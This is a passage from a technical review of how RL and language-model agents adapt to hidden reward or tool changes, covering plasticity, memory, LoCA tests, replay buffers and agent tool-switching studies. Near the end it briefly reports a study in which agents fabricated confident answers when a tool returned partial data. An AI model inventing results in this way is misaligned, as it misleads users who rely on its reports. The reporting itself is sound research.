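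PPO got steadily worse as the switches went on, a clear case of loss of plasticity. DQN declined only slightly. Researchers have proposed several causes for such declines. Some of a network's units may stop responding to any input. The weights may drift away from their random starting values, which are good for learning. The values that the network has to predict may change in size. Poor tuning may also play a part. Tang and colleagues tried six remedies:

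| Remedy | What it does | Effect on DQN | Effect on PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 Init | pulls weights towards their starting values | clear improvement | stopped the decline |
| L2 | pulls weights towards zero | no clear improvement | largely stopped the decline |
| Shrink and Perturb | regularly shrinks the weights and adds noise | no clear improvement | largely stopped the decline |
| CReLU | uses units that cannot go silent | clear improvement | not tested |
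| ReDo | resets units that have gone nearly silent | clear improvement | not tested |
| PT-DQN | combines a slow-learning network with a fast one | no clear improvement | not tested |

None of the remedies brought an agent close to the search program's performance. DQN had little plasticity to regain, and the remedies mainly helped it adapt faster after each switch. Even an agent that can still learn has to relearn after a switch, and meanwhile it eats mushrooms that carry a penalty of up to 14 each.

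Memory helped more. DQN with a reward trace equalled DQN with ReDo, the best of the remedies, and at times matched the search program. PPO also improved a lot with a trace but still declined slowly. The trace probably signals when to continue or stop. With a decay of 0.9, a single reward fades to a tenth of its initial effect in 22 steps, so the trace can't preserve the mode for a whole block. But an agent that regularly eats good mushrooms keeps the trace positive, and one bad mushroom turns it sharply negative.

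The best agent was RTU-PPO, which replaces a layer of PPO's network with recurrent units designed for fast learning. It performed almost as well as the search program, its results varied little between runs, and it showed no loss of plasticity. Part of its advantage over PPO may come from size, since the recurrent layer has 1,024 outputs and the layer it replaces has 512.

DRQN, the recurrent form of DQN, beat plain DQN but did worse than DQN with a trace, possibly because of two of its settings. It learned from sequences of 16 steps, after another 16 to warm up its memory, and these may be too short to connect a bad mushroom with the walk to the other region. Tuning also set its rate of random actions to 25 per cent of steps, compared with 10 per cent for DQN with or without a trace. The extra random actions lower its reward however good its memory is.

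For DQN, memory did no better than the best plasticity remedy. The evidence for memory in this experiment comes mainly from PPO, where adding recurrence stopped the decline and gave the highest reward.

### The freezing test

To test whether the agents were relearning or remembering, Tang and colleagues froze the weights after five million steps and let the agents continue. The recurrent agents could still use their memory. An agent that adapts entirely through memory should perform as before, while one that relies on relearning should keep following the rule for one mode.

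All the agents performed worse when frozen. DQN and PPO could collect mushrooms effectively only in the region they had been using when they were frozen. RTU-PPO's performance also dropped considerably, and Tang and colleagues infer that it had been relearning its policy at every switch as well as benefiting from its memory. But the frozen agents with reward traces and the frozen RTU-PPO did better than the other frozen agents, including DRQN, so their memory had replaced some of the relearning.

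The size of the drop in reward is a poor measure of how much each mechanism contributes, because an agent loses much more from a mistake than it gains from a success. Suppose a frozen agent eats the right mushroom 78 per cent of the time, gaining 4, and makes a mistake the rest of the time, losing 14. It averages about 0, no better than an agent that eats nothing, even though it remembers enough to choose correctly in most cases.

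A drop after freezing also doesn't show that the agent needed to relearn. While training continues, an agent's weights shift towards the current mode, even if its memory could have handled the switch without weight changes. Freezing then preserves weights that suit one mode. This is more likely here because learning stopped at five million steps, exactly at the end of the 20th block, and each agent went straight into the mode it hadn't practised for 250,000 steps. Freezing agents at several points within a block would show how much this matters.

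The absence of a drop would also be ambiguous, because an agent that has stopped eating has no reward to lose when it is frozen. The test is informative only if the agent was already earning a good reward in both modes.

It would help to run the reverse test, in which the agent keeps learning but its memory is erased at regular intervals. If erasing the memory hardly changed the agent's reward, the agent would be adapting to switches mostly by relearning.

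The existing runs could also provide more direct evidence. All the PPO-based agents in this experiment keep their weights fixed while they collect 2,048 steps of experience for each update. If RTU-PPO eats one or two bad mushrooms after a switch and leaves for the other region before the next update, it must be using its memory. If it keeps eating bad mushrooms until several updates have passed, it is relearning. Each block contains about 122 updates, so an average over a whole block, or over ten million steps, hides this difference.

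### Tasks that never end

Two alternating modes are easy to remember. Tang and colleagues also built a harder task with four regions, each with its own mushroom species. Each species' reward changes every 1,000 steps. The reward is between −1 and 1 before an adjustment that ensures at least one species is not harmful. Every 100 steps, a 10-step signal shows which region currently has the best mushrooms. New species replace those the agent eats to extinction, so there is no fixed set of modes to memorise.

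PPO, RTU-PPO and versions of both with reward traces all levelled off early in ten million steps of training. They stayed below both the search program and a simpler program that sees no further than they do. RTU-PPO with a trace was slightly ahead of the other learning agents, but its lead was much smaller than its gap to either program. In the journal version, Tang and colleagues add that the agents showed no loss of plasticity. They conclude that RTU-PPO's memory supported rapid adaptation no better than a simple trace did.

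Both search programs know the current rewards, which the learning agents have to discover, so we shouldn't expect the agents to do as well. But an agent that remembered the signal for 90 steps would always know which region to head for, even if it knew nothing about the species there. Relearning helps little here because the agents update every 128 steps and get only about eight updates before the rewards change again. Tang and colleagues therefore have good reason to call for better recurrent learning methods, though their experiment doesn't show whether the agents failed at remembering the signal, navigating or exploring.

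### Does an agent that earns reward know the hidden state?

You can't tell from reward alone whether a network represents the hidden state. Allchin (2026) tested this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* with hidden automata, small machines that move between a few states as they read symbols. The agent chooses the next symbol on about half of the steps, and the environment picks one at random on the rest. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. In the simplest example, parity, the agent has to make the total number of 1s even.

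Because Allchin knows the true state at every step, it is possible to measure both the agent's reward as a share of the best achievable and how well a probe can identify the state. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. Allchin also confirmed that the same kind of network could represent the state when trained directly to predict it, so a failed probe doesn't just mean that the network is too small.

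On parity, a weak learning algorithm earned 66 per cent of the best reward, about the same as random play at 67 per cent, and the probe did no better than chance. Five times as much training made no difference. On a similar task that requires counting in threes, the extra training raised the reward from 51 to 95 per cent, and the probe improved too. PPO usually did better, but it often learned only part of the state.

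Difficulty depended strongly on the automaton's structure. In a permutation automaton, such as parity, no symbol leads from two different states to the same one, so the agent has to keep track of the entire sequence. On 86 of the 103 permutation automata that PPO had to learn, the probe recovered less than half of what it could have, which counted as a failure. PPO also failed this test on 20 of the 50 other automata.

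Of the 106 automata that failed the probe test, only two earned at least 85 per cent of the best possible reward. Earning a high reward without representing the state is therefore possible but rare in this setting. Conversely, in one task the agent earned only 41 per cent of the best reward even though the probe could read the state well.

These machines differ from a hidden reward switch because their state follows exactly from the symbols the agent has seen. The agent has to compute the state but never has to weigh uncertain evidence. It also gets no reward until the end. On the two-lever machine, every pull provides evidence about the mode, and the last few pulls contain most of the information the agent needs. In that respect, the two-lever machine resembles the automata outside the permutation class, which were easier on the whole.

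The method can still be used here, however, because the experimenters know which mode they have hidden. A probe could test whether RTU-PPO's memory in Forager encodes the new mode after the first bad mushroom. It would have to compare the two modes with the agent in the same place. A successful agent spends mode 1 in the top region and mode 2 in the bottom one, so a probe could otherwise predict the mode from the agent's location alone.

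Even when a probe can read the mode from a network's activity, the agent may not act on it. Allchin tested this by altering the activity as if the automaton were in a different state and checking whether the agent switched to the action that suits that state. In one task where agents represented the state but performed poorly, they switched in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the training run. Random alterations of the same size caused the switch in 4 to 7 per cent. Some of the trained networks were clearly using the state, while in others the probe could read it but altering it had no more effect than a random alteration.

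## Reward changes the agent sees in only one place

In the corridor with a lever at each end, suppose an agent at the left end finds that its lever has gone bad. It should now head right from every position, including positions it hasn't visited since the switch. An agent that only stores a value for each position will still head left from most of them, because those values reflect the old reward. An agent with a good model of the corridor can work out the new directions without walking the corridor again.

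Neuroscientists use this difference to tell whether people and animals plan with a model or repeat actions that were rewarded before. In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues based a test for artificial agents on it, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA).

### The LoCA test

The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching either one ends the episode. T1 pays 4 at first and 1 later, T2 always pays 2, and nothing else pays. A one-way passage leads into a small zone around T1, so an agent inside the zone cannot leave it. Nothing signals the change in reward. The experiment has three phases:

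1. The agent trains on the whole environment while T1 pays 4, until its estimates settle.
2. T1's reward drops to 1, and every episode starts inside the zone. The agent sees the new reward and nothing else.
3. T1 still pays 1, but the agent can explore the whole environment again. At regular intervals, the experimenters pause training and test the agent from starting points roughly midway between T1 and T2.

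The first experiments used a grid of 25 × 4 squares and a discount factor of 0.97. For an agent 12 steps from both end points, T1 is worth 4 × 0.97¹¹ ≈ 2.86 in phase 1 and T2 is worth 1.43. After the drop, T1 is worth 0.72, so the agent should head for T2 instead. With this discount factor, it is worth taking up to 22 extra steps to reach an end point with twice the reward, so the best direction reverses almost everywhere on the grid.

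The score covers only phase 3. Let fᵢ be the share of episodes in the ith test in which the agent reaches T2 within a time limit, and Δ the number of training steps between tests. Then

LoCA regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ.

If an agent fails completely for 10,000 steps, succeeds half the time for the next 10,000 and always succeeds after that, its regret is 10,000 + 5,000 = 15,000. Van Seijen and colleagues also ran each learner on the new task from scratch, without the first two phases. The table gives both results in thousands of steps:

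| Learner | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Sarsa, a tenth of the step size | 283.95 | 134.82 |
| Model with full planning | 7.29 | 0 |
| Model with full planning, a tenth of the step size | 78.79 | 0 |
| Model with full planning, five times as many states | 32.98 | 0 |
| Model with shallow planning | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Model with shallow planning, a tenth of the step size | 84.83 | 1.87 |
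| Model with shallow planning, ten times as many states | 85.61 | 15.67 |

Sarsa is a model-free learner like Q-learning, but this version passes each reward back along the path the agent has just taken. Full planning uses the model to recalculate the value of every state at every step, while shallow planning recalculates only the value of the current state. An irrelevant random feature adds the extra states, which make the model slower to learn.

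Learning a model slowly doesn't raise the score, because the first two phases last long enough for even a slow learner to finish. When phase 3 begins, the model already contains T1's new reward, and full planning has updated the value of every state to reflect it. A shallow planner has an equally accurate model, but its values for distant states stay out of date until it visits them. With ten times as many states, it has many more values to correct, and its regret rises from 1.72 to 15.67.

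Learning speed from scratch does not distinguish learners that plan with a model from those that don't. Sarsa and the full planner with extra states have nearly the same regret from scratch, at 30.09 and 32.98, but only the planner has a LoCA regret of 0. However, a LoCA regret of 0 does not show that an agent adapted quickly, since it may have needed thousands of visits to T1 in phase 2.

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, which had achieved record results on Atari games by searching through possible futures in a learned model. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car reached T1 at the top of the hill and T2 by nearly stopping at the bottom of the valley. MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2.24, compared with 7.30 for Sarsa, although the same version of MuZero did worse than Sarsa when trained from scratch (15.21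 against 12.55). Its model helped, but MuZero still fell short of ideal planning on a simple task. PlaNet, another agent that plans with a learned model, could not solve the task, so it received no score.

### A yes-or-no version

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) criticises the score on several grounds. One is that it depends on the evaluation settings, such as where the test episodes start and how long they last. An agent that takes 45 steps to reach T2 fails completely if the limit is 40 steps but passes if it is 50.

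Random environments are also a problem, because even a perfect agent can reach the wrong end point by chance. If this happens in 5 per cent of test episodes, the agent's regret grows by 5,000 with every 100,000 training steps.

Their most serious objection is that good exploration or a good representation of the states can also speed up the agent's recovery in phase 3, once it can see the whole environment again. A regret above 0 therefore doesn't measure how far the agent is from ideal planning.

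The replacement measure compares the agent's average return with the best possible return in every phase, with the agent starting from states across the environment. An agent counts as adaptive if it comes close to the best return in phase 1 and again in phase 2, when it trains only inside the zone. If it succeeds in phase 1 but not in phase 2, it is non-adaptive. If it fails in phase 1, the result is inconclusive. Phase 3 becomes an optional check on whether the agent can learn the new task when it sees the whole environment.

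This version addresses the criticisms, but it no longer measures adaptation speed, because an agent passes whether it adapts in a thousand steps or a million.

### Why agents fail the test

Wan and colleagues identify four causes of failure:

- The agent plans with stored values but updates them only for states it is currently visiting.
- The model's predictions assume that the agent still follows its old policy.
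- A large replay buffer keeps supplying outdated rewards.
- With a small replay buffer, a neural network forgets places that the agent no longer visits.

To isolate the first two, they compared three learners with tables instead of neural networks, in a grid where a quarter of moves were random:

| Model predicts | State whose value the learner updates | Adapted in phase 2? |
|---|---|---|
| one step ahead | a random one | yes |
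| one step ahead | the current one | no |
| two steps ahead | a random one | no |

All three did about equally well in phase 1. In phase 2, the two that failed mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, so they earned less than Sarsa, which kept walking to T1 and collecting a reward of 1.

The learner that updates only its current state shows why. Suppose the first square inside the zone was worth 3.6 in phase 1, and the squares leading away from it were worth 3.5, 3.4 and 3.3. Phase 2 lowers the first value to 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged. At the 3.5 square, the agent now prefers the 3.4 square to the zone, so it turns away. But the best neighbour of the 3.4 square is the 3.5 square, so the agent then turns back.

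The two-step model fails for a different reason. It predicts where the agent will be after two steps, given only the first action, so its predictions depend on what the agent usually did next. In phase 1 the agent usually stepped towards T1, so if it considers stepping away, the model mostly predicts that it will come straight back. Van Seijen and colleagues had found the same weakness in an earlier comparison, where models that looked one, two and five steps ahead had LoCA regrets of 1.68, 24.87 and 34.77. When the models learned from scratch, the order was reversed, and the five-step model did best.

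Wan and colleagues think the first cause partly explains MuZero's result. MuZero saves the values it calculates while planning and later trains on them. During phase 2, it doesn't update the saved values for states outside the zone.

PlaNet and DreamerV2, a version of Dreamer from 2020, both showed the two replay problems. Each agent controlled a two-jointed arm from camera images and could hold its tip on either of two targets. Neither adapted in phase 2. With all their old experience in the buffer, they kept overestimating T1's reward and did poorly even in phase 3. When the experimenters cleared the buffer at each change of phase and refilled it with random behaviour, the agents learned T1's new reward correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

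A simpler agent, a linear version of Dyna built by Wan and colleagues, passed the test. Dyna learns from real steps and from steps it simulates with its model. In the linear version, inputs share few weights, so learning about one place hardly affects the others. This agent came close to the best return in phase 2 of Mountain Car, even when half the actions were random. A neural-network version failed with every buffer size they tried.

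### Forgetting only near the change

An ordinary replay buffer discards its oldest experience first, wherever it comes from. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, discard old experience only near the agent's latest observations:

1. Early in training, the agent moves at random, and a network learns to represent states as points. States one action apart end up close together and others further apart.
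2. When a new experience arrives, the buffer finds all stored experiences whose states lie within a set distance.
3. If their number has reached a limit, the buffer removes the oldest of them and adds the new one. The limit was one in Mountain Car and ten in the arm task.

In phase 2, new experience from the zone replaces old experience from there, while the agent's experience of T2 stays in the buffer. The method doesn't have to detect the change, so it suits a hidden switch.

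PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, and removing single steps would break them up. The method therefore keeps their sequences intact but blanks out the outdated rewards, so the network no longer trains on those rewards.

PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network Dyna agent all came close to the best return in phase 2 when they used local forgetting. With this method, DreamerV2 learned to predict a reward of about 1 at T1. With a large ordinary buffer, it predicted about 2.5, which is still more than T2's reward of 2, so planning with that model would lead to the wrong target. With a small ordinary buffer, it predicted T1's reward correctly but had forgotten T2.

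Local forgetting also used far less memory. In Mountain Car, its buffer held about 30,000 experiences, compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary buffer.

In a small grid world, two large ordinary buffers briefly gave nearly the best return in phase 2 because they contained enough new experience of T1 and still had old experience of T2. Performance then fell as the old experience dropped out. The result of the yes-or-no test can therefore depend on when the experimenters measure performance.

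Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that their tasks were easy to explore and that the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. If random movement at the start doesn't cover the environment, the network may not learn which states are close together.

### Separate models for separate places

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide the model instead of the buffer. Their agent groups states by the rewards it finds during early exploration. In every run it formed three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. The more economical version shares most of one network across the groups but gives each group its own reward predictor and its own list of experiences.

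When a classifier detects an unfamiliar reward, the agent clears the list for that group and retrains only that group's predictor. Agents with partial models adapted faster than agents with local forgetting in Mountain Car, the grid world and both versions of the arm task. The efficient version needed about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent.

Alver and colleagues also tested harder versions. One adds random noise to every reward, and another also makes the zone around T1 slippery in phase 2. The results were similar, but the noise was mild. The average reward at T1 fell from 4 to 1 while the noise parameter was 0.5, so a single visit would nearly always reveal the change, whereas one failed pull on the two-lever machine is much weaker evidence of a switch.

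The classifier could also miss some switches. It learns to recognize unfamiliar rewards from artificial examples, which contain only reward values that the agent has never received. If T1 and T2 swapped rewards, both values would be familiar, and the classifier would not have been trained to flag them.

### Newer world models

The latest of these LoCA results date from 2024. More recent experiments with DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, have mostly changed the environment's dynamics rather than its rewards. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) adapts robots to new dynamics and leaves changes in reward to future work.

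Outdated experience still harms DreamerV3's performance. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) doubled gravity for a simulated walking robot. An agent that simply kept training averaged a return of 256 in the later part of the test, while one that kept only its latest 10,000 steps of experience averaged 459. When gravity rose by only half, discarding experience lowered the return to about 716, compared with 900. Yang's change detector monitors errors in predicting movement, so a change in reward alone would not trigger it. In the LoCA test, keeping only recent experience would remove everything the agent had learned about T2.

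Discarding old experience also hurts performance when old conditions return. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) weakened the robot's motors. When the change was permanent, keeping only recent experience raised the average return from 177 to 323. When normal and weak motors alternated every 20,000 frames, the same approach lowered the return from 481 to 290.

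An accurate model may not be enough either. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* examines a DreamerV3 agent that had lost an old skill despite keeping all its experience. Its model still distinguished rewarded steps from unrewarded ones as accurately as before. Further reinforcement learning inside the model did not restore the skill in any of three runs, but imitating the best imagined attempts restored it in all three. An agent in the LoCA test might likewise model T1's new reward correctly and still walk to T1. But the old tasks' rewards never changed in this experiment, so it doesn't show that this happens after a reward change.

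A world model can speed up adaptation to a local change when agents can move freely. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, the lava in a maze became deadly. Dreamer and WorldCloner, which both learn world models, adapted fully and faster than PPO, which never reached the best performance. The agents could try new routes after the change, which phase 2 of the LoCA test prevents.

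*Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents another way to handle reward changes at end points. The agent learns features from which it can directly compute the best policy for any new set of end-point rewards, in a setting that also penalises departures from a default policy. Successor features, an older method, guarantee only a policy at least as good as those the agent has already learned. With either method, the agent still has to find out that the rewards have changed.

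None of these experiments shows a current world model a new reward in one place and then tests it everywhere else.

### What the test leaves out

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe LoCA as an analytical tool rather than a benchmark. It tests whether new reward information spreads to places the agent hasn't recently visited. The survey *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that knowledge can fail to show in behaviour until a reward makes it useful. To show that earlier experience helped, researchers therefore need to compare the agent with one that lacks it. The one-way passage makes this comparison easy, because an agent that skipped phase 1 could not know about T2.

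But the experimenters place the agent right beside the change, so it doesn't have to decide whether to look for it. If T2's reward rose from 2 to 8 instead, an agent that always walked to T1 would never find out, however well it planned.

The reward at T1 also switches only once. If it kept alternating between 4 and 1, the agent would face the same probing problem as on the steady lever, with T2 as the steady option. Local forgetting would be a handicap here too, because it erases T1's old reward, though the agent would have to relearn only the reward at T1.

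The test can also be unfair to agents that adapt through memory. Suppose an agent has learned that the reward at T1 is either 4 or 1, with equal probability, and the experimenters clear its memory before each test episode. The average reward at T1 is then 2.5, so an agent midway between the end points is right to go there. It receives 1, the episode ends, and the agent fails the test. If its memory had carried over from training, it would have gone to T2.

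## Language-model agents when the working option changes unannounced

A language-model agent usually keeps its weights fixed during a session, so it can't relearn after a hidden switch. It has to infer the change from the instructions, earlier actions and results in its context. This text is a far more detailed record than a reward trace because it contains every earlier success and failure, but a model doesn't necessarily use it well.

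Researchers test this with two tasks from psychology. In reversal learning, a participant learns which of two options pays better, and then the payoffs swap without notice, as on the two-lever machine. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the participant matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number of symbols. The participant hears only whether each match was right, and the matching rule changes after a run of correct answers. Psychologists distinguish perseveration errors (sticking to an old rule) from set-loss errors (dropping a rule that still works). On the two-lever machine, an agent that waits for five failures in a row before switching is prone to perseveration, and the win-stay, lose-go agent is prone to set loss.

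Language models can do well at text-based card sorting. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models typically reacted more strongly than people to both positive and negative feedback. In the card-sorting test that *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes, the rule changes only after five correct matches in a row, so better players face more switches.

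### Tools that silently stop working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, built a similar test out of software tools. In the main version, a user repeatedly asks the agent to find a meeting time and draft an email about it. The agent has three groups of five tools for looking up free times. Their descriptions are equivalent, but only one group works at any moment, and calls to the others return a bare failure message.

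Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. The experiment then saves the session and continues it in three ways: A works again, B keeps working, or C works for the first time. After another 25 turns, the two branches with a switch each split into three again, giving nine endings. Because the branches share a history, the branch without a switch shows how the agent would have behaved if the working group had not changed. Each of the four main models went through this tree 16 times.

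Ye uses four main measures, calculated over the 25-turn blocks that follow turn 15:

- Target share is the proportion of calls to the three groups that go to the working one.
- Set-shifting accuracy is the product of the target shares in all the blocks so far. Shares of 0.5 and 0.25 give an accuracy of 0.125.
- Task completion is the proportion of turns in which the agent calls at least one working tool and the supporting tools it needs, and takes no forbidden action, such as sending the email.
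- The single-routine rate is the proportion of blocks in which the agent calls the same set of groups on every turn.

An agent that called all three groups once per turn would complete every task, but its target share would be 1/3 and its set-shifting accuracy would be only 0.11 after two blocks and 0.04 after three.

The table shows target shares for turns 41 to 65, the first block after the session splits. The completion figures are for the branch where C starts working, and the single-routine rate covers the whole tree.

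| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C starts working | Turns completed with C | Single-routine rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 66% | 50% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 60% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 39% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 87% | 9% |

The branch without a switch changes how we should read the other columns. MiMo's share of 0.82 when A returns is weak evidence of adaptation, because the return suited its existing pattern of calls. It had made only 40 per cent of its calls to B while B was working, and had kept calling A as well. GPT-5.5 made about half its calls to the working group whether or not the session switched back to A, and its share fell only when the working group was new.

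DeepSeek tended to keep choosing one group. In 12 of its 16 runs, it sent at least 80 per cent of its calls to B just before the session split. When it later missed C in those runs, it went back to B, which is a perseveration error. The average share of 0.40 combines runs that used C almost exclusively with runs that hardly used it. Routines formed within the first few turns after a switch and rarely changed later. An average recovery time would be misleading because most DeepSeek runs either recovered within a few turns or didn't recover before the block ended.

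An agent may also need the working tools less than the completion rate suggests. In one published run, DeepSeek kept calling A after two switches. When the calls failed, it took a time from one of the supporting tools and drafted the email for 1:30 pm in Room 2A. In another run, DeepSeek found the working group and proposed the same time and room. The verifier counts only the second run as complete, but the agent in the first run had little reason to keep looking for the working group.

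### Is hedging a failure to adapt?

When C started working, GPT-5.5 made only a quarter of its calls to C but still completed 87 per cent of turns. It called all three groups on about half of all turns. Ye interprets this as hedging by an agent that has found a working tool but is unsure enough to keep using others. Claude Opus 4.8 did much the same in six further runs, making 34 per cent of its calls to C and completing 99 per cent of turns.

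Whether an agent should hedge by calling all three groups each turn depends on the penalty per call and whether the agent can retry. Suppose a completed turn is worth 1, each call subtracts c, and the agent can't retry within a turn. An agent that calls one group per turn misses the first turn after a switch, then has an even chance of choosing the wrong one of the other two groups and missing a second turn. It misses an average of 1.5 turns in a block of 25, or 6 per cent, so its average reward is 0.94 − c per turn. An agent that calls all three groups gets 1 − 3c, so hedging is better when c is below 0.03, or 3 per cent of the value of a completed turn.

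In this test, agents could retry within a turn. An agent that calls one group and tries another only after a failure completes every turn with an average of 26.5 calls per block, compared with 75 for an agent that always calls all three. Hedging therefore wastes calls, though it may save time if the agent makes them simultaneously. GPT-5.5 could not determine that exactly one group worked, or that a working tool would never fail at random. This uncertainty justified keeping the other groups as fallbacks, but not calling them after a success.

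The figures don't prove that GPT-5.5 was hedging, either. Its share was 0.25, below the 0.33 it would have had if it had called each group equally often, so it called the failing groups more often than the working one. It may have repeated the same search on every turn, starting with the old groups and reaching C only after they failed, without using what it had learned on the previous turn. The order of calls would distinguish the two explanations, since a hedging agent continues after a success and a searching agent stops.

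Whichever it was, it didn't always keep GPT-5.5 from failing turns after a switch. When C became the working option after A had worked again for 25 turns, the model completed only 69 per cent of turns.

### Instructions and descriptions

GPT-5.5 could adapt very well when told how. Ye added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded, switch groups immediately after a failure and avoid mixing groups. The table shows set-shifting accuracy averaged over the nine endings, with eight runs per model for the added instruction:

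| Model | Usual instructions | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

An agent that called one group per turn and picked another at random after each failure would average about 0.87. GPT-5.5 therefore did about as well as it could have without being told which group worked, and its low score under the usual instructions can't be due to an inability to detect switches. Gemini and MiMo hardly improved, so a missing strategy can't be their only problem.

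The instruction amounts to win-stay, lose-go, which is ideal when a working tool never fails. It also forbids mixing groups, a mistake that lowers set-shifting accuracy. If tools sometimes failed at random, the same instruction would make the agent abandon good ones, as win-stay, lose-go does on the two-lever machine.

The tool descriptions also had a large effect. In a test with five groups of cloud storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but an average of 1.15 when they were presented as rival providers. According to the first descriptions, agents needed every group to get complete information, so calling all five was reasonable.

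More informative failure messages helped less. When the message stated that a tool was temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5 called all three groups less often, but its accuracy on the tested sequence stayed about the same (0.05 compared with 0.06). DeepSeek's accuracy also barely changed. Each check used only four or five runs.

The format in which a model sees its past results can also matter. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave two older models a repeated choice with fixed payoffs, in which option B was never worse than option A. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose B 67 per cent of the time in an ordinary chat and 96 per cent when each prompt listed all the earlier results. An agent that overlooks part of its history could also miss a switch in payoffs.

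### Newer models and clearer signs of change

Newer models have superseded those in the set-shifting test. Other studies show that some models can recover from hidden changes reliably, if inefficiently, but these studies use different tasks, so they don't show whether newer models would still hedge.

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names and five tasks in sequence. Before each new task, seven of the names moved to different tools without notice. Claude Sonnet 5 finished all five tasks in every episode, with or without these changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished them in 90 per cent of episodes with the changes and 100 per cent without.

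The agents could recover with few extra calls because each name belongs to exactly one tool. Suppose the name that used to call the file reader now calls the user-listing tool. The user-listing tool's old name must now call a different tool, so the agent should try that name next and repeat this until it finds the file reader. This takes at most six extra calls if the agent already knows all the tools, and an average of 4.25 per task, since some tasks need none of the renamed tools. Finding a single tool by random search would take about 14 calls.

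Neither model used this method consistently. After discovering a changed name, Gemini called the next name in the chain within three actions in 11.0 per cent of cases, compared with 10.8 per cent for random choice. Sonnet did so in 14.1 per cent of cases, compared with 10.6 per cent for random choice.

Toh and colleagues report that recovery took Gemini 5.6 times the expected minimum number of actions and Sonnet 7.5 times. These figures overstate the effect of the changes, because both models also used unnecessary actions when the names stayed the same. After subtracting those, the changes added about 19 actions per task for Gemini and 21 for Sonnet, or between four and five times the minimum, a slow recovery that completion rates alone would not show.

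Other changes proved harder. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) altered computer environments so that a usual way of doing a task no longer worked, for example by making a folder read-only. The change was in place from the start, so it conflicted with what the model had learned in training rather than with earlier events in the session. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0 to 74.5 per cent.

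Agents that were told exactly what had changed, called informed agents, recovered an average of 72 per cent of the lost performance across the seven models. Failing to notice the change was only part of the problem, because agents that noticed it didn't always revise their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised the change in about 80 per cent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent and Grok 4.20 in only 47.1 per cent.

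The form of the failure also affects how agents respond. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents gave confident, invented answers in up to 38 per cent of runs when a faulty tool returned partial data, but tended to admit failure when the tool refused outright. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents miss silent errors more often than explicit ones. A hidden reward switch can give even less warning, because an option that now yields less reward may return no error at all.

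### Predicting a switch or living through one

In some tests, a model predicts the next correct choice, while in others it acts and must deal with the results of its own choices. Doing well on one kind of test doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) used four invented words, each with the correct answer "left" or "right". Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers for all four words reversed. A learner who understands this needs only one error to reverse all four answers, whereas one who learns each word separately makes up to four errors. The first trial with a different word after the switch has become apparent therefore helps distinguish the two kinds of learner.

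Zeng and Wang used accuracy on the key trial to decide which sessions showed this inference. A session with 12 switches had to get at least 10 right, or 83 per cent, to qualify. In qualifying sessions, people were right on that trial more than 90 per cent of the time and models about 80 per cent, but the selection rule makes this similarity less meaningful. The share of sessions that qualified is more informative. It was only 16.2 per cent for the open-weight models without extra training and much higher for people, though the researchers had excluded 17 of 58 human sessions for low overall accuracy.

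The open-weight models also had help that an acting agent would not get. After each prediction, the experimenters added the correct answer to the history, whatever the model had predicted. With only two possible answers, a model could have inferred the correct one from being told it was wrong, but it never had to continue from a record of its own mistakes.

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1-70B trained on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested it on two options that paid with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, which swapped once after 50 trials. Centaur predicted another learner's choices better than the original Llama did. But when it made the choices itself, it shifted less than Llama toward the newly better option, and in some of the 32 runs it never switched.

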